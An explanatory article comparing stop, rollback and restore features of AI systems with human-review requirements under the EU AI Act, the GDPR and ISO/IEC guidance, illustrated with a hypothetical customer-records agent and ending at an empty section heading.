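# Controllability and recoverability as design goals for AI systems, compared with procedural human-oversight requirements

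## What controllability, recoverability and human oversight mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as files, databases, browsers and payment services, so its mistakes can have direct effects, such as deleting a file or paying the wrong supplier. One way to guard against this is to design the system to be controllable and recoverable. Controllability is the property that lets a person, or another external agent, intervene in the system's functioning, for example by stopping it. Recoverability is the degree to which someone can restore the state that existed before an action, or make good the action's effects. Many rules instead set procedural human-oversight requirements, under which a person must review, approve or monitor at some point in the process. An organisation meets such a requirement by giving a person that role, whether or not the person can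 change the outcome.

The two approaches overlap, because nobody can oversee a system that offers no means of intervening. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". The dispute is over what a rule should require and what should count as proof that an organisation has complied.

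### One wrong deletion, two designs

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to maintain its customer records. The agent corrects addresses, merges duplicate entries and deletes the records of former customers. In version A, a clerk reads each change the agent proposes and approves or rejects it, and only approved changes reach the database. In version B, changes need no approval. Each change is held for an hour before it reaches the database, and a log keeps the old and new values. A supervisor can interrupt the agent at any moment, and the firm can restore any record within 30 days of the agent deleting or altering it.

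Suppose that a mother and daughter, both M. Okafor, live at the same address. The agent takes them for one person and tries to delete the daughter's entry. In version A, the clerk sees the same name twice at the same address, agrees that this looks like a duplicate, and approves the deletion. The clerk had a real chance to prevent the mistake, but version A provides no way to restore the record after approval. The firm may have last night's backup, but the rule "a clerk approves each change" does not require one.

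In version B the deletion passes through the holding area unnoticed and takes effect an hour later. On day 12 the daughter calls to ask why her monthly order has not come, and the supervisor finds the deletion in the log and restores her record. By then the warehouse has skipped a delivery and the mailing software has sent her a letter closing her account, and restoring the record reverses neither. If she had called on day 31, the record would have been lost, as in version A, and no clerk would ever have looked at the change.

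Which design loses more records depends on two rates. Let *c* be the share of wrong deletions that the clerk rejects, and *n* the share that somebody notices in version B before the 30 days run out. Version A permanently loses 1 − *c* of the wrongly deleted records, and version B loses 1 − *n*, in addition to any harm that occurs between deletion and discovery. A firm that combined the clerk with the 30-day restore would lose (1 − *c*)(1 − *n*), if the two checks catch errors independently. The definitions don't determine the real rates, but if *c* were 0.7 and *n* were 0.8, the losses would be 30, 20 and 6 of every hundred such records.

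### Controllability and its two conditions

ISO/IEC define a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so controllability in their sense does not require a person. A monitoring program that halts the records agent whenever it deletes more than fifty entries in an hour is also a controller. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and a separate one that controls it.

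A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can represent its states to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A live log without a working pause button gives a supervisor only what the first condition provides, while a supervisor with a working button but a blank screen has to guess when to stop the agent. Version B meets both conditions through its log and its interrupt. Version A arguably meets them too, but only at the approval step, where the system waits until a person permits the proposed action. The proposal on the screen shows the clerk a state, and "reject" is an instruction that the agent carries out. After approving the action, the clerk has no further instruction to give.

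A system's control points are the places where a controller can act on it: a physical switch, a function, or a subsystem that receives signals. In version B, the pause command and the restore function are both control points. In a transfer of control, one controller releases control points and another takes them over, for instance when a person takes over from software. ISO/IEC note that the handover does not itself apply any control. A supervisor who has just taken over the records agent has not yet corrected any records, and may need ten minutes to work out what the agent was doing. The specification's cost of control and cost of transfer both take such delays into account.

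A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including states people are uncertain about. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. Most of the causes that ISO/IEC list are ordinary problems, such as a broken connection, a defect or a shortage of resources. If the supervisor's network link fails while the records agent is deleting, the agent is out of control in this sense even if the firm wanted every deletion.

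Safety also differs from correct operation. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly predicts a repayment risk and so blocks a loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it has not entered an unsafe state. The Okafor deletion in version A is the reverse case. The agent proposed the deletion, the clerk approved it and the database executed it, all according to the procedure, and a customer's record disappeared. An auditor who checked only whether each step took place would find nothing wrong.

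Both conditions concern the state of the system and do not guarantee anything about the state of the world after the system has acted on it. ISO/IEC discuss this under side effects, warning that some changes to a system's environment, or to the objects it works on, cannot be reversed, particularly in manufacturing and materials processing. A cutting machine that obeys every instruction immediately still cannot undo its cuts. A system can therefore be highly controllable but hardly recoverable, so the two terms should be kept distinct.

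### Intervening, stopping, restoring, compensating

A system can have any one of these four abilities without the others, although people often group them under a phrase such as "keeping control".

Intervening, in the narrow sense, means temporarily changing what an automated process does and then letting it continue. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, contrasts this with an emergency stop, which ends the process. In his example, the driver of a self-parking car may pause it while a group of small children passes, or briefly take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, and the car then resumes parking. The supervisor in version B intervenes by telling the agent to leave any two records that share an address untouched this afternoon.

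Products often offer little between full delegation and shutting a capability off. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between users and their agents, treats bounding an action, stopping it and reversing it as one capacity, exercised before, during and after the action. In the incidents it covers, users could easily hand over authority but had almost no way to limit it. Where a limiting control existed, it usually switched off a whole capability for everyone. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through an administrator or a second device.

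*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, points out that successfully interrupting a system does not undo what it has already done. The stop can even add to the damage. An operating chemical plant holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt may release them, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order to a defined safe state. Perez sees the same sequencing problem in AI agents, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, all of which a clean stop has to close.

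Halting the records agent midway through a task can corrupt the records. To merge two duplicates, the agent deletes the old entry and then attaches that entry's orders to the new one. If the supervisor pauses it between the two steps, the orders are no longer attached to any entry. Database engineers prevent this by making the merge an atomic operation, which the system guarantees to perform either completely or not at all. That guarantee covers only changes inside the database. If the agent has already told the mailing software to send a letter at six, pausing the agent at five does not stop the letter. There is also no settled practice for shutting an agent down completely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) leaves to future work how to retire agents safely, including how to revoke their credentials and end their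 background tasks.

Restoring means putting back what was there before. The usual method is rollback, which returns a system or its data to a recorded earlier state. It requires a record from before the mistake and somebody who notices the mistake while that record still exists. It should also cover only the data that needs restoring. If the firm rolled its whole database back twelve days to recover one Okafor record, it would erase twelve days of correct changes to everyone else's records, so version B restores records individually.

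A system restored exactly to a saved state may still be in a poor position to continue. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document, saves a later edit that fails a required check, and then hits an error. Software that always restores the newest saved state would bring back the rejected edit. Retrying the failed step is also risky because the first attempt may already have changed something outside the system, and a second could duplicate that change. Zhang and Liu define "recoverability" more narrowly than the definition above, as the ability to choose a justified starting point and a permitted next action after a failure, or to not continue automatically.

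Compensation, such as a refund, is a second action that offsets the first without exactly restoring the earlier state. The firm cannot unsend the letter to the younger Ms Okafor, but it can apologise and ship the missed order free of charge. In finance, whether a firm can restore the earlier state or only compensate depends on timing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that a bank can reverse a fraudulent transaction if it catches the fraud early enough. According to Perez, once an agent has sold a client's portfolio on the open market, unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

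Some actions allow neither remedy, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents. If the records agent had sent the daughter's purchase history to her mother, no backup would help, and an apology would repair very little of the harm. For such an action, a check beforehand is far more useful than a 30-day restore.

### The person in the process

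In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, such as version A, a person must act before the system's output takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Version B fits this description as long as the supervisor actually watches. If the firm opens the log only when a customer complains, "human-after-the-loop", which Manheim and Homewood also list, is a better label.

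Other writers define "in the loop" differently. Herrmann describes the human-in-the-loop approach as keeping people able to intervene in every decision cycle. Perez quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who similarly say that a person is "in" the loop if she can intervene in an individual decision. By this definition, the supervisor in version B, who can pull any single change out of the holding area, is in the loop without having to act. Version B could therefore pass or fail a rule that requires "a human in the loop" without defining the phrase.

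Definitions of "control" and "oversight" vary at least as much. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that are either taken after the fact or part of policy and governance, and that detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, the 30-day restore would probably count as oversight, even though it is an engineering feature. Like ISO/IEC, they hold that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control.

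Manheim and Homewood write that some automated systems include people only to meet a formal requirement and are not built to respect their judgment. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that the human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". This could easily happen in version A. If the clerk received 600 proposals a day and saw names and addresses but no order histories, the firm would still meet its requirement in full. Manheim and Homewood accept, however, that a person in the loop can exercise effective control if the designers intend it and can argue that the system achieves it. A clerk who saw two different dates of birth would probably have saved the Okafor record before any harm occurred, which version B did not do.

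### What to demand and what to accept as proof

A rule for the firm could require a clerk's approval, a working restore process, or both. Existing texts combine the two. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires both human oversight and a way to stop the system in a safe state. Bengio and colleagues list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

The two designs produce different kinds of evidence. Version A leaves a list of approvals with names and times, which proves only that somebody clicked. Manheim and Homewood hold that stating that a human is in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that the developer or deployer has to argue why the method suffices for a particular risk and how it might fail. An inspector can test version B directly by deleting a record, restoring it and comparing the result with the original, which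 is the general kind of test that ISO/IEC's specification provides for. A pass shows that the record can be restored on request, but not that anybody would have noticed by day 30 that the younger Ms Okafor's record was missing. To assess that, the inspector would need to know how long the firm usually takes to discover wrong deletions. To judge version A on equal terms, the inspector would have to add some wrong proposals to the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk rejects.

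## What laws and standards require, and how compliance would be checked

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, titled "Human oversight", is mostly about how developers must build their systems. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, medicine and credit scoring. For example, a bank might use an AI system that scores loan applicants and recommends a loan or a refusal, with a loan officer at the bank making each decision. Under the Act, the company that develops the system is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

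### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

In the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them during use. This duty is close to controllability, except that it requires the overseers to be human.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. An assessor can judge a provider's choices against that aim, but the paragraph doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

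Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As a design measure, the scoring company could build a screen that hides the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own view. As a procedural measure, it could just write in its instructions that an officer should review every refusal. In *Better together?*, a legal analysis of Article 14, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that the provider chooses the measures although the deployer knows more about the conditions of use. The Act does not require the two to work out the measures together before the bank first uses the system. The provider may learn of problems later, through the monitoring that Article 72 requires once a system is on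 the market.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system, as delivered, must give the people who oversee it. The table pairs each ability with examples of what the scoring company might build and what the bank would have to arrange. The examples do not come from the Act.

| Ability | Built by the provider | Arranged by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Published error rates, and an alert when scores shift suddenly | Staff with time to follow up alerts |
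| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | A screen that asks for the officer's view first | Training and reminders |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A display of the factors behind each score | Officers who understand lending |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override function, and a way to reopen decided cases | Permission to override without a penalty |
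| (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop function, and a plan for half-processed applications | Somebody with access to it, and a manual process to fall back on |

Corrêa and colleagues sort these abilities into understanding the system and acting on it. The two groups roughly match ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability, that a system can show its state and that it can carry out instructions. Point (b) matches neither condition. It concerns the officer's awareness, which the provider can encourage but not guarantee.

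The word "reverse" in point (d) is the closest Article 14 comes to recoverability. A loan officer can reverse a refusal by approving the loan, but if she does so three weeks later, the applicant may already have lost the flat he wanted to buy. Point (d) doesn't address that loss because it covers only the system's output. It doesn't require a saved copy of the earlier state, a minimum period in which reversal must remain possible, or compensation. Article 12 requires logs, which help an overseer trace what happened but do not restore anything. With an AI agent, the output may be a payment or a deletion, so a court could perhaps read point (d) as a duty to build an undo function. On a weaker reading, the overseer need only be allowed to decide to reverse the action, using whatever means exist.

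Point (e) is the most clearly technical of the five. The provider can choose the mechanism, which may be a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", but the system has to end up in a safe state, which Article 14 does not define. If an officer stops the scoring system with 300 applications half processed, a safe state might mean that no applicant receives a letter and all 300 applications move to a manual queue. The scoring company has to plan for this before it sells the system, because the officer cannot arrange it at the moment of stopping.

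Paragraph 5 adds a procedural requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

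How much the additional person contributes depends on how "separately" the two verifiers judge. If each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 4 percent. If one always goes along with the other, the figure stays at 20 percent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two ways to organize the reviewers. They can work in sequence, with one checking the other's decision, or in parallel without knowing what the other decided, which limits the influence of one reviewer's judgment on the other's.

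### How a provider could comply on paper

Article 14 is therefore mostly a design duty, but a provider could satisfy much of it with documents and features that nobody uses. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be "enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the five things in the table, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch or minimum time per case. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the Act has no provisions on how long oversight should last.

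The scoring company could supply a manual that covers the system's limits and warns about automation bias, and build in an override function and a stop button. If the bank then gave its officers two minutes per application and none of them ever overrode a score, the company's technical documentation would not change. The Act relies heavily on that documentation to show compliance. For credit scoring, the provider also assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes that outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

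Legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), object that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman overseers who can monitor, detect, interpret and intervene, and who know when to stop the system. Like Koulu, they worry that oversight could become an empty shell, especially where people watch systems they do not understand or control. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify their choices after the fact as the best possible. The counterargument is that paragraph 1 uses the word "effectively", so a provider would struggle to defend its oversight if someone had shown that the overseers miss most errors. But someone would first have to test this, and Article 14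 does not explicitly require anyone to do so.

### Backup plans and staffing

Under Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. These are design measures, but the wording makes them optional. They mainly keep the system working, or make it fail safely, when something goes wrong. A backup server would let the bank keep scoring applications after a crash, but would not help an applicant whom the system had wrongly refused.

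The Act's procedural side is clearer in Article 26, which addresses deployers. Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom comes with an obligation to specify and test the overseers' tasks, because only the deployer knows what role it has given them. A bank could dispute this interpretation. They worry that without proper organisational oversight, the burden falls on the individual overseer, the last and weakest link in the chain.

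Authority is the most important requirement in Article 26(2) for deciding whether the officer's role is merely procedural. An officer with the authority to reject the system's recommendation can change the outcome, which might not be possible if the officer has to ask a manager each time. An inspector could check the officer's authority by comparing the job description with what happened the last few times an officer disagreed with a score.

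### Article 22 of the GDPR and the voluntary frameworks

Human involvement has a different legal effect under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) than under the AI Act, where the loan officer helps the bank meet a requirement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal can. If the loan officer genuinely takes part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The bank therefore has a reason to involve a person, and perhaps to exaggerate that person's role.

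In guidelines that Corrêa and colleagues cite, European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a "token gesture" does not count. Corrêa and colleagues find the same reasoning in the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, on a German credit agency's scores. They read the judgment as requiring human involvement that is significant and can influence the outcome. In an earlier case on the automated screening of air passengers, the court held that member states must give the officials who review individual matches "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support".

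This is a stricter test than a purely procedural requirement, because a reviewer who cannot change the outcome fails it. But it still concerns what the reviewer could do, so an officer with full authority who accepts every score might pass, at least on paper. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation presume the decisions are automated and oversee the system accordingly.

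Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions. National law, for example, may permit an automated decision if there are safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets platforms remove posts automatically but requires qualified staff at the complaint stage. In both cases, a person steps in after the decision, and the individual affected can seek a reversal. An article on Verfassungsblog questions whether such a review can always make up for harm already done. The GDPR may also change. Amendments to it were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had become law, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

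Outside the EU's binding rules, two well-known frameworks put more weight on the ability to act on the system. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. An organisation could satisfy either provision without having a person approve each output. The OECD's "repair" refers to the AI system, so a bank could retrain a faulty scoring model without revisiting the loans it had wrongly refused.

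### Dates and unfinished standards

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices.

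The July amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26, but the articles now apply to fewer systems. A system on the market before the start date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the scoring company sells its system to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged design to others without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

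AI in machinery, where a stop button most obviously matters, now comes under the separate machinery regulation. The European Commission must add comparable requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to other regulated products if product legislation already offers equal protection. The amendments also softened the general duty on staff training in Article 4, so companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires training for overseers.

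A technical standard could settle much of what Article 14 leaves open. Providers who follow a European harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline and were still working on the standards for high-risk systems in spring 2026. The international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, so national standards bodies could still comment on its content. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

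### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments with overseers. Theirs is a position paper, so it compares the two methods by argument and reports no trial of either. They translate Article 14 into sample checklist items:

- The overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI output too much.
- The overseer has had adequate training on the system's capacities and limits.
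- The system has a stop button that lets the overseer intervene.

An auditor could check these items in an afternoon by reading training records and looking briefly at the screen. A "yes" to the first item would probably mean that the officer had attended a presentation on automation bias. It would not show that she relies on the system any less. The third item establishes only that a button exists, and the auditor would have to press it to find out what it does.

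Longer lists could include items such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues see no natural end to such a list, and it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check. Checking against a list is cheap and easy to do consistently, but a company can pass without effective oversight.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups of loan officers different explanations of the same scores. Unlike the checklist, an experiment provides direct evidence of how well the officers perform.

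Measuring the detection rate more precisely takes much more staff time. If the bank plants 20 wrong refusals among its officers' cases and they catch 16, the detection rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent. If they catch 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74 to 85 percent. If planted errors make up 2 percent of the cases, to keep them realistically rare, the officers have to process 10,000 applications to see 200 errors. At five minutes each, this takes more than 800 hours. The bank also has to count the correct recommendations that officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every error.

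Langer and colleagues add that companies would need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the studies and interpret the results. A result from one bank may not apply to a hospital, or even to the same bank after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors are also hard to score. Researchers who plant a refusal based on a wrong income figure know that the officer should catch it, but whether a refusal was unfair may depend on which definition of fairness they use, and the definitions can conflict.

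An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published while the Act was still a proposal, argued that lawmakers should require randomised controlled trials of oversight before a high-risk system could enter use. The company would have to change or abandon any system whose biases overseers could not prevent. Article 14 as adopted does not require such trials. Langer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors start with a checklist and run an experiment if the answers are not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. Requiring experiments according to risk, for example for every system that can refuse people credit or medical treatment, would avoid that problem but cost more.

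### Testing the controls

Testing the system's controls is usually easier than testing the people who use them, because the tester can specify the correct result in advance. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability provides for functional tests, non-functional tests and retrospective validation, and includes sample documents for recording the results.

In ordinary engineering usage, a functional test checks whether a feature does what it should. At the bank, a tester could press stop halfway through a batch and check that scoring ends, no letters go out and every unfinished application reaches the manual queue. A non-functional test examines qualities such as speed and reliability. The tester could measure how long the stop takes when the system is overloaded. Retrospective validation usually means assessing a system already in use from its operating records. The bank could check its logs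 to see whether past stops and overrides had the intended effect.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, control is effective only if it works as intended, acts through the right control points and has acceptable side effects. A stop function that halted the scoring but also deleted the day's applications would fail the last condition. The specification also recommends designing systems with testing in mind, so that each state lasts long enough for a tester to examine and is visible to qualified staff, for instance through logs. If the system fails to reach the state the controller requested, it can return to the previous state and try again. Testers should measure the extra time this takes.

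ISO/IEC acknowledge that these tests have a limit. Developers cannot determine every possible output of a deep learning model in advance, so the system may have unidentified states. A stop function that passes in every known state might still fail in an unidentified one.

Such tests also don't measure whether officers notice errors, which they must do before they can use any control. If officers notice 80 percent of wrong refusals and the override works 99 percent of the time, the bank corrects about 79 percent of them. Perfecting the override would add less than one percentage point. If officers notice only 30 percent, the bank corrects at most 30 percent, even with a perfect override. A functional test can reveal a broken control, which would make the officer's vigilance useless, but once the control works reliably, most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether officers will notice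 errors.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's approach

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so it does not settle what Article 14 means, but it shows what a regulator would look for.

It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. A provider can build in the way to intervene and supply much of the information. The freedom to override and, to some extent, the overseer's intentions depend on the employer.

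Poland's public employment service shows how the third condition can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers were authorized to change these categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An auditor who checked only whether advisers had the authority to override the algorithm would have found that they did. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. However, management targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without properly reviewing them.

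The EDPS recommends regular external audits to find such problems, covering training, workplace culture and the interface as well as the software. Auditors should also examine how far staff depend on the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This rate justifies a closer look but does not prove that the officers were careless. If the tool was right in 95 percent of cases, officers who corrected every mistake would also have agreed with it 95 percent of the time. Having officers record their own assessment before they see the tool's could separate the two explanations, and the EDPS suggests that auditors consider this sequence.

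When there are too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS accepts sampling but warns that it finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. People whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. The EDPS therefore wants samples that represent different groups, and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The EDPS also describes Threat Image Projection, a method from X-ray screening that comes close to a permanent experiment. It inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The bank could do something similar with invented loan applications, spreading its 200 planted errors over a year of normal work. This would cost far less than a separate study. It would work only if the officers could not tell the invented applicants from real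 ones, and it would still cover only the kinds of error somebody had thought to plant.

The EDPS calls for standard metrics to assess how well overseers detect and correct errors. If the European standard for Article 14 includes such a metric, providers who want the presumption of compliance will have to measure overseers' performance. If the standard requires only training records and a stop button, a checklist will be enough to qualify for that presumption.

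## The argument for design over a human step, and the replies

The case for requiring systems that people can stop and reverse, instead of requiring a person's approval, combines ideas from law, public policy and safety engineering. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

1. An organisation can add a human step, and prove that it did, whether or not the step catches errors.
2. People who check automated output miss many of its errors.
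3. A check that misses many errors can do harm, because it makes a poor system look safe and moves the blame to the person checking.
4. Nobody can prevent a harmful action without some means of controlling the system before or while it acts.
5. Measures built into a system depend less on people's attention than procedures do, so they should come first.

The conclusion is that rules should first require ways to stop a system and reverse its actions, and should add human review only where it prevents harm that those features can't. The first three premises are objections to human review and provide no support for stop functions or rollback, so a reader could accept all three and still reject the conclusion.

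### Why a human step appeals to lawmakers

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, examines EU policy on automated decisions by courts and public agencies. She gives two reasons why human oversight appeals to lawmakers despite its known weaknesses. It is easy to add, because legal procedures already assume a human decision-maker and the law can keep its existing concepts. It is also easy to observe, because the system records that somebody pressed the button or ticked the box. Both advantages hold even if the official gave the case no thought. When lawmakers come to value oversight for its own sake, she argues, it becomes an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

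Koulu analyses policy documents and earlier research, so her article shows how a shell could form but not how often this happens. Design features can become shells too, as when a firm logs a backup every night for years but never tries to restore one. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point about stop buttons. He writes that if the user of a fully automated system could satisfy the draft AI Act merely by being able to press stop, oversight would be a "very thin requirement". The premise still counts more heavily against approval steps, because a restore function is much easier to test than a reviewer's judgment.

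Lawmakers have sometimes treated the two approaches as compatible. Koulu describes a 2020 European Commission white paper that listed four forms of human oversight: review before a decision takes effect, review after it does, live monitoring with the ability to intervene, and operating limits set at the design stage. Under that list, designing a driverless car to hand control to a person in certain conditions counts as human oversight.

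### When a weak check is worse than none

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Drawing on earlier studies of how people use algorithmic advice, Green concludes that people cannot reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them. For instance, judges in several US jurisdictions often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which leads to more detention.

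Green also argues that human-oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's concerns about its quality still apply.

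Green's main example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, even an investigator who accepted only one false match in ten would accept about ten false matches for every four true ones. Green holds the companies and police leaders more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

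His remedy is a two-stage institutional review. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for the decision. It would consider whether that use is unacceptable on principle, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, preferably from tests with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments need the council's approval to use.

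This remedy does not require a stop button or a restore function. Green says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. His argument about legitimacy also applies to recoverability, since "we can always undo it" might reassure a city council as much as "an officer checks every match". But the Detroit police could not undo their arrest of a man by releasing him.

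Green examines government decisions about individuals, but organisations give AI agents many tasks of a different kind. Few people would object on principle to software that merges duplicate customer records, and the firm can usually reverse the merge. For such tasks, the first flaw he identifies, that people are poor checkers, matters more than the second.

Laux also looks to institutions for the remedy, but he keeps the overseers and plans for their failures. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who correct it afterwards through reviews, audits or appeals. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His answer is "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts assume that officials may fail or abuse their power, and this makes it safer for citizens to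 trust the government. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

- **Justification:** the organisation shows, ideally with tests, that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on one client for repeat business.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, in case one is biased or corrupt.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body holds all the power, and others can check its work.
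- **Justiciability and accountability:** people whom a decision harms can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how the oversight works and how well it performs.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years is harder to capture but has had less time to learn the system. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He doubts, for example, that the Act's rule requiring two people to confirm a biometric match would make the judgments more accurate, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their views. If accuracy is the aim, he would add a third person. He reasons from theory and reports no trial, but he shows that the failures of human review can be used to argue for better institutions as easily as for rollback.

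### Control and oversight depend on each other

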